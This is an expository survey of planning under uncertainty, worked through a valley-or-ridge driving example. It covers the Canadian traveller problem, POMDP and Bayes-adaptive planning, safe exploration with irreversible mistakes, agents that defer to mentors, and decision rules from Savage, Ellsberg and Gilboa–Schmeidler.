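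Suppose the soft ground lies some way into the valley, and a vehicle that meets it loses $r$ hours going in and coming back before taking the ridge. Driving in without scouting then takes $6.8 + 0.2r$ hours on average. Scouting takes 7.8, so it is faster on average only if the retreat takes more than 5 hours. In the CMAX example, the vehicle lost 2 hours and the average was 7.2. Driving in can be the faster way to test the ground because the vehicle loses time only on the one trip in five when the floor is soft, whereas scouting adds time to every trip. This assumes that the vehicle can turn back.

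*Optimal UGV-UAV Cooperative Partitioning and Inspection of Shortest Paths* (2026) credits the problem to Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, who published it in 1991. That same year, Qi and Poole formulated navigation on uncertain maps as a Markov decision process in *High Level Path Planning with Uncertainty*.

The problem is hard because the best move depends on everything the traveller has seen. Each uncertain road is open, blocked or not yet seen, so seven roads allow 2,187 states of knowledge and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. Finding the policy with the shortest expected trip is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are easy to check, such as counting the combinations of open and blocked roads that leave a way through. A traveller who doesn't know the probabilities might instead want a guarantee that the trip will never be longer than a fixed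 multiple of the best route in hindsight. That version is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

### Planning over a few uncertain roads

The calculation is manageable if only a few roads are in doubt. *Navigation Planning in Probabilistic Roadmaps with Uncertainty* (Kneebone and Dearden, 2009) treats this case as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the planner can't see the whole state. The robot knows where it is, but with $m$ uncertain roads it could be in any of $2^m$ possible worlds. It keeps a probability for each world and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every observation, including unreliable ones. The policy gives an action for each combination of location and probabilities.

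In one small example, the best route runs through point A if a certain road is open and through point C if it is blocked. If both cases are equally likely, the best policy is to go to a third point, B, look at the road from there, and then continue to A or C. B is not on the best route in either case, so a planner that finds the best route for each case and picks one of them would never go there.

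With 20 places, four uncertain roads and probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, the full problem has about 65 million states. Treating the roads as independent reduces this to under 300,000, but the planner then can't use the fact that one obstacle may block two roads. Kneebone and Dearden tested both versions on six random maps with five uncertain roads each. They compared both with a planner that accounts for the risk of collision and replans at a blocked road, but ignores what it will learn later. Solving the full model approximately gave an average cost 0.4 to 7.5 per cent lower than that planner's, but planning took up to 1.8 seconds instead of a few thousandths of a second.

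On the map with the largest saving, the average cost was 986 for the comparison planner, 987 with independent roads and 912 with the full model. All of that saving came from using one road's status to predict another's. For the valley, this suggests that testing one patch of soil may be more useful than the single-road calculation implies, if other roads cross the same soil.

On a larger map, the planner can leave out most of the uncertain roads. Veys, Stadler Kurtz and Roy (2024), in *Generating Sparse Probabilistic Graphs for Efficient Planning in Uncertain Environments*, start with routes over ground that is certainly passable, then consider a direct shortcut between each pair of points. They keep the shortcut if

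$$\frac{h}{\rho h + (1-\rho)\,\ell} > k,$$

where $h$ is the length of the certain route, $\ell$ is the length of the shortcut, and $\rho$ is the probability that all the uncertain regions nearby are impassable. The ratio is an upper limit on how much the planner could lose by leaving the shortcut out. If soft ground counts as impassable, the valley has $h = 10$, $\ell = 6$ and $\rho = 0.2$. The bottom of the fraction is then 6.8, the expected time with perfect information, and the ratio is 1.47. If the probability of soft ground were 0.9, the ratio would be only 1.04. With $k = 1.2$, the planner would keep the valley on the map in the first case and drop it in the second.

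Veys and colleagues also add links around the edges of uncertain regions, so a robot that finds a region impassable can go round it without retracing its route. They tested the method in simulation on a map of the MIT campus with 60 regions, many of them walkways that might be closed. A robot that avoided all uncertain regions travelled 56 per cent further on average than the best route in hindsight. With shortcuts chosen at $k = 2$, the excess fell to 28 per cent, while planning time rose from 4 to 112 seconds. A robot that used the same reduced map but knew in advance which shortcuts were open would have travelled only 3 per cent further than the best route. Most of the remaining loss therefore came from discovering closures on the way, not from shortcuts missing from the map.

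More recent work often uses several robots. *Optimal UGV-UAV Cooperative Partitioning and Inspection of Shortest Paths* pairs a ground vehicle with a drone. A robot discovers damage only when it reaches the damaged point, as with mud halfway along a valley. *Belief-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding under Map Uncertainty* (2026) guides many robots by adjusting the costs in an existing planner.

### Assuming that unknown ground is passable

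A much simpler method uses no probabilities. The planner assumes that unknown ground is passable, follows the shortest route, and replans when it meets a blocked road. Algorithms such as D* Lite make replanning fast by reusing earlier calculations. If there is a way through, the robot will eventually find it.

The optimistic route length is also useful to a planner that does model uncertainty, because no real route can be shorter. *Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields* (2025) compares this length with that of the shortest route that avoids every doubtful obstacle. Its planner considers inspecting only obstacles that an optimistic route meets first, although this can leave out others that might be worth inspecting.

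The harm done by the optimistic assumption depends on the map and on how good the available probabilities are. In *On the Impact of Uncertainty for Path Planning*, Guzzi, Chavez-Garcia and colleagues simulated trips on 100,000 random maps, each with seven uncertain roads, to compare the optimal policy with three simple rules. The optimistic rule treats every unseen road as open, the pessimistic rule treats every unseen road as blocked where it can, and the threshold rule uses only roads that are at least 50 per cent likely to be open. All three rules replan when they see new roads.

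The optimistic rule had the worst average on the random maps, but the differences were small. Under every policy, trips averaged at most about 11 per cent longer than the best route in hindsight, and on about 60 per cent of trips all four policies took that route. The threshold rule did as well as the optimal policy when the probabilities were accurate, but clearly worse when they were inaccurate. The optimal policy did better because it avoided rare trips that can be several times as long as the best route.

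Guzzi and colleagues also used two real maps, one of a building with nine doors that might be locked and one of rugged ground with eight passages that might be impassable. The optimistic rule came much closer to the optimal policy on these maps than on most random ones. Two maps are too few to establish which rule is usually better outdoors, but they show that the ranking from random maps may not hold on real ones. All the simulated probabilities were also calibrated, meaning that 70 per cent of the roads given a 0.7 probability of being open were open. The 0.2 for the valley may not be calibrated.

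Lee and Ornik studied whether a robot should detour to a viewpoint. Their program repeatedly places an imaginary obstacle on the shortest route and finds the new shortest route, which builds up a set of plausible routes. Roads that appear in many of these routes are considered important to see. The robot then takes the route with the smallest length after subtracting a reward for the important roads visible along it. If the reward is zero, the method is the same as the optimistic planner.

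They tested it on a terrain map of Charleston, West Virginia, with up to three large obstacles.

| Probability of blockage | Optimistic planner | Planner with a small reward for looking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 147.6 | 150.5 |
| 0.2 | 153.4 | 151.3 |
| 0.4 | 157.4 | 152.1 |
| 0.6 | 159.4 | 152.8 |

Looking raised the average cost by about 2 per cent when nothing was blocked and lowered it by about 4 per cent when the probability of a blockage was 0.6. Lee and Ornik placed the obstacles at critical points, such as the narrow part of a valley, so this test favours looking. On randomly generated maps, a larger reward lowered the average cost only from 43.4 to 42.6, and the optimistic planner did better on a third of the maps. On maps with six areas of high ground instead of four or five, looking raised the average cost from 42.4 to 43.9. Lee and Ornik suggest that these maps offered more alternative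 routes, which reduced the penalty for turning back. The formula with the retreat time $r$ also implies that a planner should spend less time avoiding a retreat when the retreat is short.

### Repeated trips

If the vehicle has to make the trip many times, the first crossing of the valley also serves as a scouting trip. Suppose it tries the valley once and then keeps to whichever road is faster. On average, the first trip takes 8.8 hours and each later one takes 6.8, so $n$ trips take $6.8n + 2$ hours. Ten trips take 70 hours, compared with 100 if it always takes the ridge and 88 if it always takes the valley.

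For a general probability $p$ of soft ground, the trial and the trips after it take $6n + p(4n + 10)$ hours on average. This is less than the ridge's $10n$ if

$$p < \frac{4n}{4n + 10}.$$

| Trips to make | Trial stops paying when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.80 |

With ten trips ahead, the vehicle should try the valley even if the floor is probably soft. At $p = 0.7$, the first crossing would take 15.8 hours on average, but the ten trips together would take 95 hours instead of 100. If softness varied independently from day to day, the threshold would stay at 0.29 however many trips remained.

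An hour of scouting before the first trip brings the total to $6.8n + 1$ hours, one hour less than with the trial. If the probability is $p$, the trial wastes $10p$ hours on average and scouting wastes 1, so scouting is better whenever $p$ is above 0.1, however many trips there are.

MacDonald studies the harder case in which a robot repeats a task on a map whose obstacles it has to learn from scratch, and proves that this problem is PSPACE-hard. MacDonald also notes that a trip's effect on later trips may matter less as the last trip approaches. In the example, if $p$ is 0.5 and nobody can scout, the vehicle should try the valley with three trips left but not with two.

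### Bayes-adaptive planning and optimism

Bayes-adaptive planning puts this reasoning into the shortest-path equation. The state now includes the planner's belief $b$, the probability it gives to each possible model:

$$V(s,b) = \min_a\Big[c_b(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_b(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s',b')\Big]$$

The cost $c_b$ and the probabilities $P_b$ are averages over the models, weighted by the belief $b$. After the vehicle reaches $s'$, Bayes' rule updates $b$ to $b'$. An action that reveals something makes the belief more informative, which lowers the expected remaining cost, so the planner needs no separate reward for learning. With $p = 0.5$ and ten trips to make, the calculation gives 100 hours for staying on the ridge, 85 for trying the valley and 81 for scouting first, so the planner scouts.

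*Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) uses a similar method for the Canadian traveller problem. Each observation also changes the probabilities for other roads, and the planner minimises conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead of the average.

The method needs a prior over models, and it can't learn about a model that the prior leaves out. The number of possible beliefs also grows very quickly, so on a large map the planner has to approximate.

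Optimism in the face of uncertainty avoids planning over beliefs. The planner keeps a set of plausible models, as in robust planning, but acts as if the best of them were true. When the probability of soft ground ranges from 0.1 to 0.4, as in the earlier example, it uses 0.1, estimates 7.4 hours for the valley and takes that route, whereas the robust planner takes the ridge. If the valley floor is firm, the vehicle has found the faster road. If it is soft, the optimistic models are no longer plausible and the vehicle takes the ridge from then on.

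An optimistic planner doesn't consider how many trips are left, so it may send the vehicle through the valley on the last trip, when it can no longer use what it learns. It can also fail to scout, because if the floor is firm in the best plausible model, scouting appears to add an hour without any benefit. For the same reason, an optimistic planner in Kneebone and Dearden's example would go straight to A and never look from B.

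*OPINE-World* (2026), by Courtis, Li and Sanner, combines optimism with a separate search for things worth testing. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The system writes a program that predicts the effects of its actions, then follows a plan that should reach the goal if the program is right. If the plan fails, the failure reveals an error that matters for reaching the goal. But such plans can't test a rule for which the program has no concept, so the system also gives each kind of object and action a priority for exploration:

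$$1 - \frac{\text{times the most common result occurred}}{1 + \text{number of tries}}$$

An untried action has an uncertainty score of 1, and one that has given the same result in all nine tries scores 0.1. If ten tries split evenly between two results, the score is about 0.55. The games are deterministic, so mixed results mean that the program is missing some relevant distinction, much as a model of the valley might lack soil moisture. When Courtis and colleagues removed the component that tracks these uncertainties, the system's score fell from 78 to 58 per cent. That component also influences how the system writes its programs, so the drop may not be due entirely to worse exploration.

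### Seeking disagreement instead of avoiding it

Planners that use neural world models often can't calculate how useful an observation will be. They can instead subtract an exploration bonus from the cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) - \beta\,u(s,a)$$

This is the penalty for doubt with the sign reversed. If two equally likely models predict 6 and 20 hours for the valley, the mean is 13 hours and the standard deviation is 7. With $\beta = 0.5$, the valley scores 9.5 hours, so the vehicle chooses it over the ridge. That is the right choice only if the vehicle will make at least three trips, but a fixed bonus is the same however many trips it will make.

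*EpicWorldModel* (2026), by Feng, Ost and colleagues, uses such a bonus when the goal may be out of sight. Their neural network makes ten predictions of what the robot will see after a sequence of actions. The planner ranks a sequence higher if its predictions are close to an image of the goal, and gives it a bonus for the variance among them. The predictions come from one model given different random inputs, not from an ensemble of separately trained models.

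They tested it in simulated kitchens, where a robot had to drive to a fixture such as a fridge.

| Share of the goal visible at the start | Successes without the bonus | Successes with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 50–80% | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 80–95% | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 95% or more | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

The bonus helped when the goal was mostly hidden, and may have hurt slightly when the goal was clearly visible. Six trials are too few to measure the benefit well, and the loss of two successes out of 22 could easily be chance. In a larger comparison with 60 trials per method, the success rate was 45 per cent for a model that makes a single prediction, 72 per cent for the new model without the bonus and 80 per cent with it. Most of the improvement therefore came from predicting several possible futures.

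These results are consistent with the case for penalising disagreement. In the kitchen, the robot can turn its head, see where the fridge is and use that on the same trip. A planner working from old records has no later trip on which to use what it learns, so surprises harm it without any benefit. A program can also seek disagreement at one stage and penalise it at another. The driving program described earlier used disagreement to decide where to collect more data, but when learning how to drive, it discarded imagined runs with too much disagreement.

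A bonus works only if the disagreement is about something the robot can find out. Feng and colleagues justify their bonus by treating each random input as a possible world that an observation could identify. That fits a hidden fridge, which stays in one place, but not wind on the ridge road. Crossing times there would still vary after a thousand trips, so the vehicle would keep receiving a bonus for each one.

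## When a wrong turn cannot be undone

In every version of the example so far, the vehicle arrives in the end, after 20 hours at worst. Suppose instead that soft ground traps it for good one time in ten. The valley then takes 6 hours with probability 0.8 and 20 hours with probability 0.18, and with probability 0.02 the vehicle never comes out. If $L$ is the loss from a trapped vehicle, expressed in hours, the valley's expected cost is

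$$0.8 \times 6 + 0.18 \times 20 + 0.02L = 8.4 + 0.02L.$$

This is less than the ridge's 10 hours only if $L$ is below 80 hours, or ten eight-hour days of driving. Most owners would value the loss of a vehicle at more than that and take the ridge.

Scouting becomes more attractive. With a scout who is always right, the total stays at 7.8 hours whatever $L$ is, because the vehicle never drives onto soft ground. With a scout who is right 90 per cent of the time, the total is $8.28 + 0.002L$, which is lower than the ridge road's total for any $L$ below 860. The planner needs a finite figure for $L$, because the ridge road must also have some tiny chance of ending the trip for good. If $L$ were infinite, both roads would have infinite totals and the planner could not rank them.

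Without a trap, having more trips ahead always strengthened the case for trying the valley once. Now a trapped vehicle also misses every later trip. If each missed trip counts as a loss of $v$ hours, trying the valley once and then keeping to the faster road pays over $n$ trips only if

$$v < 170 - \frac{90}{n}.$$

The limit is 80 hours for one trip and 161 for ten. It stays below 170 however many trips there are, because each extra trip increases both what the vehicle can lose and what it can gain.

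### Why learning by trial breaks down

These calculations depend on a known 2 per cent chance of a trap. When the chance is unknown, a planner would normally estimate it by trial and error, and many learning algorithms guarantee that this works. They usually guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions $T$, so the average regret per decision approaches zero. The learner makes mistakes early on, but each one adds a limited amount of regret, and the learner can do better next time.

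Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show how this fails with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a state that gives no reward, and neither state has an exit. The learner can't tell in advance which action is which. The problem resembles Grand-Clément's repeated fork, except that the traveller can't go back and try the other branch. A learner that chooses by coin toss gets half the possible reward on average, however many rounds there are, so its average regret never falls.

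Researchers who prove guarantees for learning by trial and error usually avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some assume that someone periodically returns the learner to the start, or that every state can be reached from every other. Others measure regret only from the state the learner has ended up in, so a learner trapped in a terrible state has no regret if no action available there would do better.

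Optimism was a good reason to try the valley when the vehicle could turn back, but it is especially dangerous when a wrong turn cannot be undone. An optimistic planner treats an untried action as if it led to the best possible outcome.

### Entering only places with a way back

One response is to explore only where the vehicle can get out again. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) require that the vehicle can return to where it started with at least a chosen probability, given the planner's current information about the terrain. Turchetta and colleagues (2016) use a Gaussian process to predict which places are safe, and let the vehicle enter a place only if it can reach and leave it through places that are safe with high confidence. Both tested their methods on simulated Martian terrain. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that neither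 method has a bound on regret.

Suppose the vehicle sinks where the ground's softness reaches 10, and softness changes by at most 1 between neighbouring stretches of the valley. The vehicle measures 4 at the entrance, so the next five stretches can be at most 9 and are safe to enter. It drives five stretches in, measures 6, and can go three further. If it measures 9.5 at stretch 30, the next stretch could be as soft as 10.5, so it turns back. The next stretch might actually be 9, and the ground might get steadily firmer from there to the far end, but the vehicle can't check without risking sinking. Turchetta and colleagues prove that their method eventually explores all the ground it can safely reach and leave, which may not include the goal.

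The planner also has to identify one-way steps, such as a bank that the vehicle can slide down but not climb. According to Plaut and colleagues, the method of Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) identifies these steps from the order of events in recorded trips. If "top of the bank" always comes before "bottom of the bank", the program treats the descent as irreversible. This can be too cautious, since drivers may never have needed to go back up.

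Moldovan and Abbeel proved that finding the best plan that satisfies the return condition is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm searches a smaller set of safe plans and may miss the best one. The required probability is also hard to choose well. In the example, the vehicle has a 98 per cent chance of getting out of the valley, so a requirement of 95 per cent allows the valley and one of 99 per cent forbids it, regardless of $L$ or the length of the ridge road. A vehicle that makes 100 independent excursions, each with a 99 per cent chance of return, has a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all.

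All of these probabilities come from the model. If the valley floor is a crust over mud, a planner whose model doesn't include crusts will rate the way back as safe until the vehicle breaks through.

### Using only actions that have worked before

A planner can also give up exploration altogether. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers a planner that starts with no model of its actions, only records of successful runs, and must produce a plan that cannot fail. One example is a team of tiny robots that delivers a drug inside the body and probably could not replan if something went wrong.

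In classical planning, each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which are true after it. Stern and Juba's program treats everything that was true every time an action was taken as a precondition of that action. It counts only recorded changes as effects. Suppose a truck drives from A to B, picks up a package there, and takes it to C. From this run, the program infers that the truck can drive from A to B only when the package is at B. If the truck makes the same drive in a later run while the package is somewhere else, the program drops that false precondition.

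The true preconditions held in every successful run, so they are always on the program's list, and any action the program allows will work. The list also protects against unnoticed effects. Suppose that starting the engine switches on the headlights, but they were already on before the engine started in every recorded run. The recorded runs show no change, so the program doesn't list the effect. But "headlights on" was true every time, so it becomes a precondition, and the program still correctly predicts that the headlights will be on afterwards.

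The cost is that the planner sometimes finds no plan although one exists. Stern and Juba prove that the following number of runs is enough to keep this rare:

$$m \ge \frac{2\ln d \cdot |A|}{\epsilon}\left(|X| + \log_2\frac{2|A|}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $|X|$ is the number of variables that describe a state, and $d$ is the largest number of values a variable can take. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the planner then solves at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the solvable problems drawn from the same distribution as the recorded runs. With 20 actions, 10 yes-or-no variables, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 5,400 runs are enough. Even then, the planner's report that no plan exists is weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable. If 90 per cent of problems are solvable and the planner solves 90 per cent of those, 47 per cent of the problems it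 fails to solve have a solution.

Ordinary planning software can use the learned model directly, so computation is not a major obstacle. But the planner can use only actions that appear in the records. Stern and Juba leave what driving one road reveals about driving another for future work. In their version, "drive the valley" is therefore unavailable, and the planner takes the ridge whatever a scout reports.

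The proof also assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state, which is not true of soft ground that traps the vehicle one time in ten. Suppose someone has crossed a soft valley once. The program would remove "firm ground" from the preconditions and treat the crossing as safe. It could not correct this mistake from the records, because they contain only successful runs and so leave out every run in which the vehicle gets trapped.

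### Pessimism about models, with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can take new actions but assumes the worst about them. The agent assigns a probability to each of a possibly infinite list of world models and updates these probabilities as it observes more. At each step it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$, then finds the policy with the best worst-case result among them. Cohen and Hutter adapted the agent from an earlier optimistic one by replacing the best case with the worst.

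Suppose a landslide has lengthened the ridge road to 30 hours, and the agent considers three models of the valley floor: firm (0.8), soft but passable (0.18) and a trap (0.02). At $\beta = 0.9$ the agent needs to include only the first two models, so its worst case for the valley is 20 hours and it takes that route. At $\beta = 0.99$ it must also include the trap, and if $L$ is large it takes the ridge road.

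An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. It first draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate the mentor's value, meaning how well the mentor would do. It defers if this value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin. On Cohen and Hutter's scale from 0 to 1, if the mentor's value is 0.7, the agent's is 0.4 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent defers with probability 0.15. It also defers whenever its own pessimistic value is zero.

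Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event $E$ within a chosen limit of computational complexity, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial probability for the true model $\mu$. The proof uses a second model, identical to the true one until $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero. The constant $c_E$ is this second model's initial probability divided by $w(\mu)$. Until $E$ happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative probability. If $\beta$ is high enough, the second model is always in the set. Any plan that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or defers.

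The designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it, but they need a very high $\beta$. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee requires the agent's models to cover 99.99999 per cent of the probability. Cohen and Hutter point out that a period in which the mentor takes every action can raise the starting probability of the true model. Raising it to 0.5 would reduce the requirement to 99.9995 per cent.

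The result also requires the true model to be on the agent's list. The list can include every model a computer could run, which makes this assumption easy to accept but the calculation intractable. The guarantee covers only actions that cause the event immediately. If the vehicle drives onto a crust that gives way ten minutes later, the event to avoid is "taking an action that will probably trap the vehicle", which may be too complex for the guarantee to cover.

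### Asking for help in unfamiliar places

Plaut and colleagues replace the list of models with a measure of distance. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The program then finds the most similar earlier situation in which it queried the mentor because of unfamiliarity and the mentor took that action. If the distance between the current situation and the earlier one is below a threshold, the program accepts the proposal. Otherwise, it queries the mentor. It also queries the mentor at random now and then so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

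For example, suppose the mentor has driven through valleys with 8 and 12 per cent soil moisture, and the threshold is 2 percentage points. If the algorithm proposes a valley at 11 per cent, the vehicle proceeds because 11 is within 2 points of 12, but at 30 per cent it asks the mentor first. The method assumes local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the action the mentor would choose there. The difference in safety is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

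The threshold gets stricter as the number of decisions grows, because a wrong turn can spoil every decision after it. With one feature such as moisture, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.1 for 100 decisions and 0.01 for 10,000. If the total probability of a fatal mistake stayed at 1 per cent however many decisions there were, the expected loss could be about 1 per cent of all the rewards. That probability therefore has to approach zero for the average regret to do so.

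With the stricter threshold, both total regret and the number of requests grow more slowly than $T$, even though some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the program. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such result for problems with infinitely many states. Regret here is the mentor's expected reward minus the program's when both start in the same state and then act separately, so a program in Hell gets no credit for choosing well there. But if the mentor is poor enough to drive onto the crust, the program may do the same.

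Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, because it has to compute distances between situations perfectly and one of its steps takes a lot of computation. An experiment in Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* suggests how hard it is to recognise unfamiliar situations. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a program trained on levels with a coin at the right-hand end collected it about 95 per cent of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin, the program ran past it to the wall. They then let the program hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. Using ensembles or other standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs to decide when to hand over worked no better than handing over at random at the start of a level.

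Two simple rules did better. Under the first, the program asked for help when its preferred action had a low probability. Under the second, it decided at random at each step whether to ask, so the longer a level went on, the more likely it was to have asked. Plaut explains that the second rule works only because running to the wrong place is harmless in CoinRun. In the valley, a vehicle that asks for help after making no progress for an hour may already be stuck.

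### Whether a cautious agent ever acts

One objection is that an agent cautious enough to be safe will never do anything. Cohen raised a version of this in a forum post with the same title as the paper (posted as michaelcohen, 2020), writing that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a person. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah raised the stronger worry that the agent might always defer to the mentor.

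Cohen and Hutter's theorems rule this out in the long run. For any fixed $\beta$ below 1, the probability that the agent defers to the mentor approaches zero, and the agent's policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's. It can also become better. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

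But these theorems set no limit on how long this takes, and Cohen expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it starts acting. The mentor could still be driving when the vehicle finishes its ten trips or wears out. Cohen and Hutter also cite an earlier experiment in which Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Without further assumptions, the objection is correct. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, even with local generalisation, an algorithm that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The algorithm can avoid this if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. "Take the valley if moisture is below some level" is a simple rule, but an adversary who chose each day's moisture exactly could always pick a value for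 which the learner didn't yet know the answer. If the moisture has some random spread, as it would with natural weather, the rule is learnable and the guarantee applies.

In the 2025 result, the bound on the number of requests grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of features that describe a situation. The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows only how the bound grows and can't be used to estimate how many requests a real system would make.

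| Features | Share of a million decisions | Decisions before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |

A vehicle that assesses the ground by moisture alone could soon need little help, but with ten features, the bound still leaves room for it to request help with most of its first million decisions. This is because the number of situations to cover grows exponentially with the number of features, and the program learns only from its requests. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from existing records could reduce requests considerably.

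### When there is nobody to ask

Without a mentor, an agent can still decline to act, or switch to a fallback that is safe but achieves little. Plaut reports a test of quitting in which 12 language models used software tools to carry out 144 simulated tasks. Adding instructions on when to quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness score by only 0.03. Another language model gave the scores. The test did not include a prompt that emphasized safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

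*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives a guarantee for a simplified version of the problem in which the agent decides at each step whether to use a learned policy or abstain. Abstaining earns no reward and doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had used the policy. Plaut's algorithm divides situations into small regions and tries the policy only in regions close enough to familiar situations. It stops using the policy in a region once the evidence shows that the policy does badly there. It never tries the policy in the most distant regions, although the policy might work well in some of them. The algorithm can explore farther from familiar situations when it expects to make more decisions.

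Regret again grows more slowly than the number of decisions, but only slightly more slowly when there are many features. With ten features, the bound is proportional to $T^{11/12}$. The proof assumes that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and that the payoff from acting changes gradually between similar situations. The second condition lets the agent detect dangerous ground as it approaches, while its losses are still small. This condition would hold for a valley floor that gets steadily softer, but not for the crust, which can bear the vehicle's weight at one point and give way a metre further on.

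## Choosing a decision rule

Suppose again that soft ground costs time but never traps the vehicle. The planner can then compare the valley, the ridge and scouting on five measures, all in hours:

| Measure | Valley | Ridge | Scout first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time under the nominal model | 6 | 10 | 7 | Valley |
| Expected time, soft ground at 0.2 | 8.8 | 10 | 7.8 | Scout |
| Worst expected time, soft ground at up to 0.4 | 11.6 | 10 | 8.6 | Scout |
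| Worst outcome | 20 | 10 | 11 | Ridge |
| Worst regret | 10 | 4 | 1 | Scout |

A planner that considers only the worst outcome does not scout, because a vehicle that scouts and finds a soft floor then has to take the ridge an hour late. It would not scout even if scouting took one minute, because no scouting result can bring the worst outcome below 10 hours. A planner that minimises worst-case regret does scout, because scouting wastes one hour on either kind of floor, while choosing a road without scouting can waste 4 or 10 hours.

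The choice of rule often doesn't matter. Scouting has the lowest expected time whenever the probability of soft ground is between 0.1 and 0.75, so a planner who is sure the probability lies in that range can scout without deciding how to weigh the possibilities. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards for a planner with a set of priors. Choosing one option over another is "objectively rational" if the chosen option's expected result is at least as good as the other's under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst expected result is at least as good as the other's worst. With a range of 0.1 to 0.4, choosing to scout is objectively rational against both roads. If nobody can scout, choosing the ridge over the valley is only subjectively rational, so the planner needs a rule.

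### Savage's case for averaging

Leonard Savage gave the standard argument for minimising expected cost in 1954. He proved that a person whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if minimising expected cost under a single set of probabilities. The most disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle. If two plans have the same result in some case, that case should not affect the choice between them. For example, if both plans send the vehicle through the valley when the ground is firm, the planner should compare only what they do when it is soft.

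This principle supports two properties that the shortest-path equation relies on. Under consequentialism, a decision at a junction depends only on what can still happen from there. Under dynamic consistency, a planner who reaches the junction still prefers the original plan. A planner with both properties can work backwards from the destination, and free information can never raise its expected cost.

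However, the axioms only require a planner's choices to be coherent, so its probabilities can be inaccurate. The nominal planner can satisfy every axiom even though it gives soft ground a probability of zero and never scouts. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2004) argues that Savage's axioms are "neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality". Savage's argument is therefore strongest when the 0.2 has a good source, such as a long record of comparable valleys.

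### Ellsberg's urn and the worst of several priors

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described situations in which many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's axioms. In one version of his best-known example, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A winning bet pays 10.

| Bet | Winning balls | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
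| Black | 40 | 3.3 |
| Red | 0 to 80 | 0 to 6.7 |
| Red or yellow | 80 | 6.7 |
| Black or yellow | 40 to 120 | 3.3 to 10 |

Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices. The first implies that black is more likely than red, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow is in both options. Ellsberg denies that such people are confused. He calls their behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and says that a simple rule can describe it.

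Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, supplied axioms for a rule that fits. The person considers a set of priors $C$ and values each option by its worst average:

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

Here $f$ is the option and $u$ measures how good each result is. If the set contains every mix of red and yellow, black is worth 3.3 and red is worth 0, while "red or yellow" is worth 6.7 and "black or yellow" is worth 3.3. The rule reproduces both choices that Ellsberg described. The robust planner's rule in the third row of the first table is the same rule stated for costs.

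Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the usual axiom that mixing two options with the same third option must leave their ranking unchanged. They require this only when the third option has a guaranteed result. When one of two tracks was blocked and nobody knew which, tossing a coin between them lowered the worst expected time from 12 hours to 8. Their axioms allow a planner to value this kind of hedging.

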